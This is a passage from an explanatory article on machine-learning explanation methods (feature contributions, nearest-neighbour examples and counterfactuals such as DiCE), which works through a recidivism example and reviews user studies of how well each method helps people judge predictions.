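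But AXE can't settle the argument about body-mass index. It ranks features by the absolute size of their scores, so an explanation with every sign reversed would get the same result. It would probably also accept a feature that closely tracks the one the model uses. For a judge or a doctor, the most useful part of a contribution is often whether the feature raises or lowers the score. It is safer to choose the method according to the question, using contributions with a stated baseline for "why is this score higher than usual?" and querying the model directly for "what if this value were different?"

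### What the impossibility results prove

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about methods that are both "complete" and "linear", such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

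A feature's contribution can't show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose two models use only the number of priors, and both give log-odds of −0.1 for no priors and 0.4 for two. If the baseline is no priors, completeness means that the contribution for a person with two priors must be +0.50 in both models. Yet with a third prior, the log-odds could rise to 0.65 in the first model and fall to 0.15 in the second.

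The theorem extends this to any number of features. If the possible models include reasonably flexible ones, such as ordinary neural networks, no rule for reading these scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model responds to changes near the case, including whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the feature has any local effect.

The scores still correctly divide up the distance from the baseline, so the theorem doesn't show that they are false. It also doesn't apply if the reader knows that the model is linear. In the invented example, dividing the contribution of −0.25 by the difference of −1 prior gives the coefficient, +0.25 per prior. Sarpong and Commey misread the result as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP satisfies both requirements, and the theorem concerns what people can infer from its scores.

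Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether the worst-case failures matter in practice. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then moved single features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether the output would rise or whether it was sensitive to the feature. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

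Their remedy is to run the model again with changed values. Checking how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in ten features could take about 20,000 runs if the model may behave in complicated ways, but a loan officer who wants to test one specific change needs only one run.

### What a reader can use

Contributions show the direction and size of each feature's effect relative to the baseline, which a global importance chart can't. They also show how close the decision was if the display includes the total. For example, the 25-year-old's total of 0.40 is not far above zero. Some displays rescale contributions to percentages of their combined size, which would turn +0.60, −0.25 and −0.18 into 58%, −24% and −17%. Contributions a tenth as large would produce the same percentages, so this format hides how far the features moved the prediction.

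The most practical benefit of per-feature contributions is that they can reveal implausible reasons for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of test posts from the same source. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy was only 57%.

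They also tested this on people, with a classifier they had deliberately trained to call any husky in the snow a wolf. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same photographs with the influential parts highlighted. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible reason rose from 12 to 25. No control group looked at the photographs twice without the highlighting, so some of the change may be due to the second look. The flaw was also unusually easy to recognise, because people already know that snow in the background is no reason to call a dog a wolf.

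Most errors don't have such an obviously bad reason. For example, the model made the same prediction for A and B, but was right only about A. Compared with the average case, A's contributions are +0.72 for age, −0.50 for priors and +0.12 for the charge. B's are +0.42, 0 and −0.18. Youth is the main reason in both cases, and is no less plausible for B. Contributions describe how the model reached its score, so a judge would need other information about B to see that the score was misleading.

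## What do similar past cases reveal?

Once the court knows that B did not reoffend, that outcome can help it assess the next defendant who resembles B. A nearest-neighbour explanation shows such cases alongside the prediction.

### Finding the nearest cases

Retrieval takes four steps:

1. Choose a representation, meaning the list of numbers that stands for each case. For tables, the features themselves will do. For images or heart traces, designers often use numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its prediction.
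2. Scale the numbers, so that no feature dominates merely because of its units.
3. Compute the distance from the present case to every past case. A common choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.
4. Show the k cases with the smallest distances. The designer chooses k.

To compare past cases with the 25-year-old who has 2 priors and no felony charge, the designer could divide differences in age by 10 and in priors by 2.5, roughly their standard deviations among the five past cases, and count a differing charge as 1. B is three years older and has one more prior, so B's distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.50. A is two years younger and has one fewer prior but faces a felony charge, so A's distance is √(0.2² + 0.4² + 1²) = 1.10.

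| Case | True outcome | Distance | Distance without the charge | Distance without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | did not reoffend | **0.50** | 0.50 | 3.16 |
| A | reoffended | 1.10 | **0.45** | **2.45** |
| D | did not reoffend | 1.79 | 1.79 | 16.12 |
| C | reoffended | 2.37 | 2.15 | 9.49 |
| E | did not reoffend | 2.81 | 2.62 | 25.10 |

B is the nearest case and did not reoffend, which casts doubt on the prediction. If the designer leaves out the charge, A becomes the nearest case and supports the prediction. Skipping the scaling also puts A first, because a year of age then counts as much as a prior offence. The model and its prediction are the same in all three columns. A judge who sees only "the most similar past case" could doubt or trust the prediction because of a design choice that isn't shown on the screen.

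The ranking also doesn't show whether the nearest cases are near enough to matter. D comes third in the first column, but is 16 years older and has no priors. Printing the distance wouldn't help much because people have no scale on which to judge it, as *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out. Readers can compare three features themselves, but *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) warns that when there are many features, the neighbours may be too complex for people to interpret. According to *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020), examples are better suited to data with some structure, such as images or text.

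### True outcomes or the model's predictions

Designers also choose whether to label each neighbour with the model's prediction or the true outcome. The model predicts that both A and B will reoffend. If the display shows only these predictions, both cases agree with the prediction for the 25-year-old, but this only means that the model treats similar people alike, as most models do. B's true outcome is evidence about whether the prediction is correct. Showing both labels is better still, because the judge can then see that the model was wrong about B, a very similar case.

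One neighbour is weak evidence about whether a prediction is right, though. The model gives the 25-year-old a 60% chance of reoffending. Even if that figure is right, four in ten people like this defendant will not reoffend, so it isn't very surprising to find a nearest neighbour who didn't.

The rule for selecting examples can also hide the contrary evidence. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, describe several rules, which would give the judge quite different examples:

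- Justification shows the nearest case whose true label matches the prediction. The judge would see A and never learn about B.
- Neutral support shows the nearest case from each class and withholds the prediction. The judge would see A and B.
- Persuasion shows the nearest case with the predicted label and the furthest case with the other label. The judge would see A and E, a 50-year-old who looks nothing like the defendant.

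Liu and colleagues expect the persuasive rule to cause over-reliance, and they used it only to test their method. Programs can also retrieve the nearest case with a different prediction. *DisCERN* (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) uses that case as the starting point for a counterfactual.

Some researchers consider it a defect if the most similar past case contradicts the prediction. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) require that case to belong to the predicted class. They argue that people will disregard a model that justifies calling an image a cat by showing a similar image of a dog, even when the model is right. A contradicting case can indeed make people rely too little on a correct prediction. If the 25-year-old does reoffend, B's outcome will have pushed the judge towards the wrong answer. But if the program always hides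 such cases, the examples will look equally supportive whether the prediction is right or wrong.

There is some evidence that neighbours contain useful information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which participants tried to spot deceptive texts, and found substantial potential value in showing two nearest neighbours. Participants were more accurate with the neighbours than without an explanation. However, they were also more accurate when the display highlighted random words, so the improvement doesn't prove that they used the examples' content.

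### What agreement among neighbours can show

With more neighbours, the mix of their outcomes becomes a rough measure of uncertainty. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) presents an interface using this idea for a neural network that classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG) as normal or one of three abnormal types. The interface retrieves the 50 nearest beats from the training data, shows their label counts in a bar chart, and overlays their traces.

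If 45 of the 50 neighbours are normal, the prediction "normal" is safer than if only 25 are. Ten neighbours with a different label are also more worrying if they are the ten closest. The traces can also show why the neighbours' labels differ. In one example, 30 neighbours had an abnormal rhythm and 20 were normal, and many of the normal ones had a higher T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace. A doctor could then check the T-wave of the present beat, but a doctor who saw only a probability of 0.6 would not know to look there.

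Eleven physicians and three medical students tried the interface. They agreed with 48% of the wrong predictions when they saw neighbours and 73% when they saw the parts of the trace that LIME picked out. For correct predictions, the figures were 70% and 64%. The study was small, with four wrong predictions per person in each condition, and it had no prediction-only control. Participants who didn't agree with a wrong prediction often wanted more information rather than rejecting it. That could still be a good result in a hospital, because a doctor can order another test.

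Agreement is less informative when there are few similar cases. The 25-year-old's three nearest neighbours would be B, A and D. Two of the three did not reoffend, but D is hardly comparable. With five neighbours, every defendant would be compared with the same five people. In the ECG data, one abnormal type made up only 0.8% of the beats, and the network classified 70.4% of these correctly, compared with 98.3% of all beats. An unusual case may have mostly common cases as its neighbours, and if those agree, the prediction will seem more reliable than it is.

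Small samples are also noisy. Suppose 60% of people like the defendant reoffend. With five neighbours, there is a 32% chance that most did not reoffend. With 50 neighbours, the chance is about 6%, but finding 50 people who closely resemble the defendant takes far more data.

Labels can be unreliable too. The physicians who labelled the ECG data could see the beats before and after each one, while the network received only the single beat. As a result, some beats look almost identical but have different labels. More data of the same kind would not remove this disagreement, because it comes from missing information. In court records, "did not reoffend" might mean only that nobody caught the person.

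The distance can also depend on the wrong features. Liu and colleagues simulated this with pictures of two made-up insect species that differ in head and body size but not in tail length or texture. When the distance used all four features, the nearest neighbour's label was always correct. Accuracy fell to about 80% without one of the two useful features, and to 50%, no better than guessing, with only tail length and texture. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends checking the neighbours of wrongly predicted cases in validation data, because they often suggest a better set of features or a better distance. Developers should do this before showing the examples to anyone making a real decision.

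### Do the neighbours reflect the model?

The distances in the table don't depend on the invented model. If the court replaced it with one that ignored age, the neighbours would stay the same. They would still be useful evidence about the defendant, but they wouldn't explain how the model reached its prediction.

Hanawa and colleagues turned this into a test. They ranked the training cases by similarity using a trained network, then again using a network with random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the similarity measure depends little on what the network learned. Distances between raw inputs necessarily failed, because they don't use the network. Euclidean distance passed when computed in the last hidden layer, the final set of numbers a network computes before its output, but failed when computed over all the hidden layers together. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*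 (2016) credits the idea of looking for neighbours in a hidden layer to Caruana and colleagues in 1999.

Cases that are close in the last hidden layer tend to get similar predictions because the network computes its output from that layer's values, but they may not look similar to people. The invented model's only internal result is the log-odds, and on that scale the third-closest case to the 25-year-old is E, who is twice as old, has twice as many priors and faces a felony charge. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in a network that accurately distinguished butterflies from moths but retrieved neighbours that looked quite different from the photograph being classified.

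Liu and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training a network on both the correct labels and people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. When laypeople used neighbours from this network to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, without seeing its predictions, they were right 79.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that this was 15.3% higher than with neighbours from a network trained only on the labels. A designer could instead choose examples with a separate network trained only on the similarity judgements, but then the examples would come from a different model than the prediction, which Liu and colleagues call persuasion rather than justification.

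The measure that did best in Hanawa and colleagues' tests counts two cases as similar if learning from them would push the network's weights in the same direction. The most similar training case belonged to the predicted class 99.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% for Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer. The measure is faithful to the model, but that is a drawback for spotting errors. A judge would most want to see B, but the measure ranks A first and B last in the invented model, because B's outcome would push the model away from predicting that the 25-year-old will reoffend.

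*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) measures faithfulness by how often cases with the same explanation also get the same prediction, a property called consistency. For example, a 33-year-old with 2 priors and no felony charge also has B as the nearest neighbour, but the log-odds are −0.08, so the model predicts that this person will not reoffend. B can't fully explain both predictions. The consistency score depends on which cases occur in practice, so a system that scores well in one court may need to be checked again in another.

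Designers can avoid the problem by predicting directly from the neighbours. A k-nearest-neighbour model predicts the most common label among the k closest training cases, so the examples are faithful by design, as *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) explains. The ECG interface worked this way, using a vote among the 50 neighbours. In the running example, a model that used one neighbour would predict that the 25-year-old will not reoffend. But this is a different model, and a court would need to test its accuracy before using it.

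### Adjusting for the differences

A judge who sees B still has to decide how much a difference of three years in age and one prior matters. Property appraisers handle this kind of problem by taking the sale prices of similar houses, called comparables, and adjusting each price for how that house differs from the one they are valuing.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, use a model to estimate these adjustments. Their method traces a path from the comparable to the present case, ideally changing one feature at a time, and estimates how much the model's prediction moves at each step. It then adds these changes to the comparable's true price. In their example, one comparable sold for $600,000:

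| Step | Change in price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

The same method adjusts a second comparable from $710,000 to $662,300. The average of the two adjusted prices, weighted by similarity, is $620,200, but the model's prediction for the house is $504,600. Part of the gap arises because the method starts from true prices, and the model had underestimated both comparables, by 7.6% and 11.3%. The rest arises because the path only approximates the model. The model's predictions for the first comparable and the present house differ by $49,800, while the adjustments lower the price by only $29,300. The table also lets an appraiser question individual adjustments, such as $44,800 for a twentieth of a mile.

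In the invented model, lowering B's age to 25 raises the probability from 62% to 66%, and removing one prior then lowers it to 60%. The two changes almost cancel out, so the model gives no reason to expect an outcome different from B's. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their method on probabilities in this way, but they tested it with people only on numerical estimates.

In the main experiment, 330 online participants estimated house prices or salaries and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Each person saw comparables in one of four displays: alone, with a fitted regression line, with adjustments from LIME, or with the step-by-step path. The number of comparables varied from one to four. People who saw the path made smaller errors than those who saw the other displays (p < .0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = .0008), while the other three displays did not differ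 significantly. Errors were smaller with two comparables than with one, but larger with four than with three. Ratings of helpfulness and ease of use did not differ significantly at the study's strict threshold of .005.

Every group saw comparables, so the experiment can't show whether giving people comparables is better than giving them a prediction alone. The displays also included a combined estimate, such as the $620,200 above. In the researchers' computer tests on house prices, the path's estimate was the most accurate. Participants may therefore have done better partly by copying a more accurate estimate. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant who saw the LIME adjustments said they checked that the direction of the adjustments made sense and then followed the combined price.

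Other students used the similar houses to correct the model's predictions. One noticed that the model had underpriced those houses and raised an estimate above its prediction. Another found this impossible when the model had overpriced some of the houses and underpriced others. People can make this kind of correction only if the display includes true values.

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked the small, single-feature steps because they resembled their own work. One warned that the imaginary houses along the path have no market price, so each step could add uncertainty. The method also requires someone to choose suitable comparables first, a task the professionals described as one of the hard parts of the job.

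## What does a counterfactual reveal?

A counterfactual describes only what the model would predict for an imaginary case. For the 25-year-old with 2 priors and no felony charge, it might read, "If this defendant had been 32, the model would have predicted no further offence." No court can check whether that prediction is correct, because the 32-year-old does not exist. Similarly, the imaginary houses in Zhang and colleagues' method have predicted prices but no sale prices.

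### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. A program looks for the changed case c that makes this sum as small as possible:

yloss(f(c), y) + λ × dist(c, x)

Here x is the real case, y is the desired prediction and f(c) is the model's output for the changed case. The first term measures how far that output is from y, the second measures how far the changed case is from the real one, and λ sets how much distance counts.

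Suppose yloss equals the log-odds of the changed case when they are positive and zero otherwise. Leaving the 25-year-old unchanged then gives a total loss of 0.40. A version aged 28 with one prior has log-odds of −0.03 and, on the scale used for similar cases, a distance of 0.50. With λ = 0.5, its total loss is 0.25, so the program chooses it. With λ = 1, its total loss is 0.50, so the program changes nothing and the prediction doesn't flip. Programs therefore have to check that the result is valid, meaning that the prediction changes.

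Three versions of the defendant flip the prediction with small changes. The table measures distance in two ways, both dividing age differences by 10 and differences in priors by 2.5:

| Changed version | Log-odds | Straight-line distance | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25, no priors | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Age 32, 2 priors | −0.02 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| Age 28, 1 prior | −0.03 | **0.50** | **0.70** |

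By straight-line distance, the closest version changes two features, although changing either one far enough would also work, so the closest change is not the simplest. If the program adds up the differences instead, changing age alone ties for closest. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) describes adding up the differences as the most common choice.

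### What else designers ask for

Many methods also aim for sparsity, which means changing few features. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) gives the usual reason, that sparse counterfactuals are easier to interpret. For the 25-year-old, a designer who wants sparsity would show "age 32", even though it is farther away in straight-line distance.

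A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that the changed case could exist. A program might remove both priors but leave a prison sentence for one of them on the record. Some methods prevent this by staying close to real data. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested one that searches near typical training cases of the desired class. But plausible counterfactuals aren't always the most instructive. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

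A counterfactual is actionable if the person concerned could make the change it describes. A rejected borrower can ask for a smaller loan but can't become younger. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe a system that warns a man he has a high risk of heart attack. He can't act on being told that a woman would not have received the warning. Their search method can assign a penalty to each change, and an infinite penalty rules a change out.

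Restricting counterfactuals to changes a defendant could make is reasonable when the reader is the defendant seeking a better outcome, but it can hide what a judge needs to know. If a prediction flips when only the defendant's recorded sex changes, the model is using sex, and the judge may want to overrule the prediction. A restricted explanation would never show this. Designers should decide who the explanation is for before they restrict the search.

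Because several changes can flip a prediction, some methods return a varied set. The best-known is DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. It chooses k counterfactuals together by minimising:

average yloss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

Diversity is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, it equals 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they have little in common. According to *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), DiCE scales differences in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, and can finish by undoing unnecessary changes.

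The three flips in the table show what the diversity term does. Suppose similarity is 1/(1 + distance) and the weights are DiCE's defaults, which *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives as 0.5 for distance and 1.0 for diversity. All three versions flip the prediction, so yloss is zero under the loss used above.

| Pair shown | Weighted distance | Diversity | Total (lower is better) |
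|---|---|---|---|
| No priors; age 32 | 0.38 | 0.77 | **−0.39** |
| Age 32; age 28 with 1 prior | 0.30 | 0.59 | −0.29 |
| No priors; age 28 with 1 prior | 0.33 | 0.56 | −0.23 |

The selected pair leaves out the closest counterfactual because that one resembles both counterfactuals in the pair. A reader who assumes that DiCE always shows the closest counterfactual would overestimate how much the input must change to flip the prediction.

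Larger sets of counterfactuals are also harder to fill. On a hospital dataset with more than 200 features, the share of DiCE's counterfactuals that flipped the prediction fell from 99% when the program searched for one counterfactual to 68% when it searched for eight. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the share stayed at 100%.

### When contributions and counterfactuals seem to conflict

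The 25-year-old's 2 priors contributed −0.25 compared with the average case, so they lowered the predicted risk. Yet removing them changes the prediction to "will not reoffend". A judge who saw both explanations could easily think one was wrong.

The contribution is negative only because it compares the defendant's 2 priors with the average of 3. The counterfactual compares them with none, and removing both lowers the total by 0.50, from 0.40 to −0.10. Stating the reference point for each explanation resolves the conflict.

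Fernández-Loría and colleagues have a more basic objection to contributions. A contribution explains a score, but people usually want to know about a decision, and a feature can move the score a long way without affecting the decision. One of their examples has three features, each equal to 1, and approves a case if this score is at least 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The score is 22, and the Shapley values of A₁, A₂ and A₃ are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ never affects the decision, even though its Shapley value makes it look the most important. Setting A₃ to 0 leaves a score of 2, which is still enough for the same decision. If A₁ and A₂ are both 0, the score is 0 whatever A₃ is.

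Computing Shapley values for the decision itself solves that problem, but the values still don't show which changes would reverse the decision. Suppose one lender refuses anyone who has a low income or wants a large loan, and a second lender refuses only people to whom both apply. Both lenders refuse an applicant with a low income who wants a large loan, and in both cases the Shapley values are 0.5 for income and 0.5 for the loan. The first lender would approve the application only if both things changed, while for the second lender either change would be enough. In another example by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a feature has a Shapley value of exactly zero because its positive and negative effects cancel out across the orders in which features are added, yet changing that feature alone reverses the decision.

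One proposed kind of counterfactual replaces features with reference values, such as the average, instead of searching for the smallest change. An explanation is a set of features that changes the decision when all of them are replaced, but not when only some are. With the average case as the reference, age is the only explanation for the 25-year-old's prediction. Setting age to the average of 35 lowers the log-odds to −0.20 and changes the decision, while setting priors to the average of 3 raises them to 0.65 and does not. If the reference for priors is zero, priors become a second explanation. This kind of counterfactual therefore depends on the reference point as much as a contribution does.

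The same thing happened with real loans. The researchers trained a logistic model on data from Lending Club, an online lending platform, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refusals they examined. When the reference was average values, one refusal had 6 counterfactual explanations and another had 15, and the only one they shared was that the loan was too large. When the researchers instead used the values expected for similar approved applicants, the explanations no longer included the loan amount. The only explanation for the first applicant's refusal was then that their income was $32,568 lower than expected.

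The objection to contributions is weaker for an additive model whose display includes the total. A judge who sees a total of 0.40 and a contribution of +0.60 for age can work out that an average age would bring the total to −0.20. The judge can't do this when features interact or when the display shows only a ranking. Fernández-Loría and colleagues say they don't mean to condemn importance scores, which weren't designed to explain decisions.

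### Testing whether top features are necessary or sufficient

Mothilal and colleagues used counterfactuals to test the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest. They measured two properties:

- necessity = the share of requested counterfactuals that a program can find by changing only that feature
- sufficiency = the share it can find by changing any features, minus the share it can find while that feature stays fixed

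For the 25-year-old, age and priors each count as necessary, because changing either one alone can flip the prediction. Neither is sufficient alone, because raising the age flips the prediction with the priors fixed at 2, and removing the priors flips it with the age fixed at 25. Together they are sufficient, because only the charge can then change, and a felony charge would only raise the risk.

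The researchers tested 200 cases from each of three datasets on income and credit. In the German credit data, changing any one of the top three features produced fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often less than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced almost all of them. Keeping a top feature fixed hardly ever preserved the prediction in the German credit and income data (sufficiency was close to zero). In the Lending Club data, a loan grade assigned by the lender dominated the predictions, and changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual.

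These results don't show that the rankings were wrong. The German credit test compares one feature with the 17 outside the top three, which together offer more ways to flip a prediction. The researchers also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case, and changing a yes/no feature alone can produce only one. Higher-ranked features tended to be more necessary, with one exception in the income data.

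Mothilal and colleagues conclude that feature contributions and counterfactuals complement each other. Contributions estimate how strongly a feature's value supports the prediction across many combinations of the other features, while counterfactuals show whether changing that value would reverse the prediction. In their example, both features equal 1, and the model predicts yes if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. The first feature has a much larger weight, but the sum is only 0.55, so lowering x₂ to 0.49 is enough to change the prediction.

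For the hospital dataset, where the model predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, DiCE highlighted the measurements staff took on arrival, LIME highlighted the patient's main complaint, and SHAP highlighted demographic features such as age. Someone checking that model for bias could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they used SHAP or DiCE.

### What one counterfactual leaves out

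The counterfactual "If this defendant had been 32" shows only one way to change the prediction. Being 28 with one fewer prior would also have changed it. The reader also can't tell from this single example what the model would predict at 40, although in the invented model every age above 32 gives the same answer.

VanNostrand and colleagues showed 252 online participants the decisions of a random forest that approved or rejected loans. Some participants saw counterfactuals with single values, such as an income of $1,000, and others saw ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. Those who saw ranges answered questions about the system more accurately, felt they understood it better and were more confident in their answers. Whether the explanations used numbers, sentences or pictures made no significant difference to understanding. The study's method guarantees that every value in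 the range changes the decision. Some other methods don't guarantee this, so a borrower could meet the stated condition and still be refused.

A counterfactual also doesn't show the influence of the features it leaves unchanged. The counterfactual "age 32" doesn't mention the charge, but changing the age to 32 changes the prediction only because there is no felony charge. With a felony charge, the log-odds at age 32 would be 0.28 and the prediction would stay the same. People who assume the unmentioned features are irrelevant will misjudge cases where those features differ.

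The size of the change gives some indication of how secure a prediction is. Case C, with a probability of 0.81, would need to be 25 years older or have six fewer priors for the prediction to flip. The 25-year-old, with a probability of 0.60, would need to be seven years older or have two fewer priors. This could help with uncertainty awareness, although a probability on the screen would be easier to read. Small changes can also flip confident predictions in models less regular than this one.

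A counterfactual is more useful when the reader doubts a particular input. If the court suspects that both priors belong to somebody else, the counterfactual shows that this mistake would change the prediction. If the court doubts only one of them, it would have to run the model again, because the counterfactual only covers removing both. With one prior fewer, the log-odds are 0.15, so the prediction would stay the same.

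A counterfactual does not show whether the model's prediction is right. The prediction for case A would flip if A were ten years older, and the prediction for case B would flip if B were eight years older. These explanations are similar, but only A reoffended.

### Mistaking a flip for a cause

If a clerk deleted the 25-year-old's two priors from the database, the prediction would change, but the defendant would be as likely to reoffend as before. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods such as DiCE work with the trained model. They find what would change its output, which may have little to do with what causes the outcome in the world. This is easy to forget because people also say "if X had been different, Y would have been different" when they talk about ordinary causes.

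*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested whether people make this mistake. In the first experiment, 93 participants imagined advising Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a penthouse apartment. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The system and its counterfactuals were invented for the study.

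For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The counterfactuals made them more willing to recommend the factors (p < .001 against each of the other groups). But compared with the prediction alone, the counterfactuals did not significantly change how well participants thought the factors predicted salary (p = .36). This suggests that the counterfactuals specifically affected beliefs about causes. Recommendations for a degree and for changing sector hardly changed, perhaps because they were already high.

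The overall effect was small, so Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and found it again. This time, half of the participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor linked to high salaries doesn't necessarily cause them. Among those who saw counterfactuals, the note lowered the recommendations (p = .01) to a level not significantly different from those of people who saw only the prediction. Such a note is easy to add, and any display of counterfactuals should probably include one. The experiment doesn't show whether the note would still work after a loan officer had seen it many times, since participants spent an average of only 8.6 minutes on the task.

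### Do the usual quality scores match what people value?

Developers mostly compare counterfactual methods by scores, such as proximity and sparsity, that they can calculate without involving users. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included an evaluation with users. Both they and Liedeker and colleagues have recently tried to check the scores against people's judgements.

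Choudhury and colleagues began with a pilot in which 20 online workers imagined that a lender had rejected their application. In each of 20 scenarios, the workers chose between two sets of changes that would get the loan approved. They preferred the option with better proximity in 63.81% of cases and the sparser option in about 69%. The researchers take this as a sign that the standard scores fail to capture what people want.

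However, the 63.81% figure comes from pairs the researchers picked because the closer option did worse on a second score, so it is not a general success rate for proximity. The second score was a weighted distance that counted some changes as harder than others. The researchers set the weights themselves, and participants chose the option with the better weighted score only about 36% of the time. The pilot therefore shows that plain proximity matched participants' choices more often than the researchers' guesses about which changes people find difficult. Participants also disagreed about difficulty. One ranked further education as the hardest change to make, while another put credit score last and education in the middle.

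In the main study, 41 people each had two interviews. The first used 25 choices to estimate how hard each person found each kind of change, and the second tested the resulting personal weights on new scenarios. Participants chose the option that scored better under their own weights 80.2% of the time. They also had limits on the changes they would accept. For example, one person ruled out any income rise above 20% because it would mean changing jobs. Rounding the figures made no difference.

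The researchers combined these findings in a model that first discards options beyond a person's limits and then picks the one that person would find easiest. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly (84%), but those choices came from the study it was based on, and the researchers warn that it may predict new people's choices less accurately. All the scenarios also put participants in the applicant's place, whereas a loan officer has no reason to prefer changes that the applicant would find easy.

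Liedeker and colleagues asked for ratings instead of choices. Their 167 participants judged 85 counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people by level of obesity, and patients by whether they had heart disease. The ratings covered whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged these into one quality rating and compared it with seven standard scores.

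Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality rating, and the correlation was weak (0.31). This score measures how much closer the changed case lies to training cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Proximity, sparsity and the remaining scores all had correlations below 0.1 in size. The correlations also varied by subject. A score for how unrelated the changed features are to each other correlated negatively with satisfaction for mushrooms and positively for obesity, and no score correlated significantly with any rating for heart disease. Combining several scores generally predicted the ratings less accurately than guessing the average.

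The study could reliably detect only strong correlations because it had just 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, and all of them came from a single method. It is still good evidence against using these scores instead of asking people, since the scores would have to correlate strongly with people's ratings to be a useful substitute. A reader who rates an explanation as satisfying may still be unable to tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

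## What happened when the explanation types were tested side by side?

Most experiments on explanations test feature scores, either alone or against similar cases. Cau and Spano (2025) point out in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* that far fewer test counterfactuals. When one experiment includes several types, all the groups work on the same task with the same model, so the explanations are easier to compare.

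Two of the broadest comparisons seem to contradict each other. Wang and Yin found the most support for feature contributions and reported that counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration, whereas Cau and Spano reported that counterfactuals raised accuracy and that feature contributions gave no advantage.

### Three aims, tested on two tasks

Wang and Yin concluded from earlier research that a good explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when the model is uncertain, and help them calibrate their trust in it. An explanation can do one of these without the others. For example, an importance chart can improve understanding without helping anyone judge an individual prediction.

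The experiments, published in 2021, used two tasks. In one, 782 participants judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants judged whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge about recidivism than about forests.

The control group saw only the prediction. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation (feature importance, feature contributions, nearest neighbours or a counterfactual). If the groups were equal in size, each had about 156 people on the recidivism task and 112 on the forest task.

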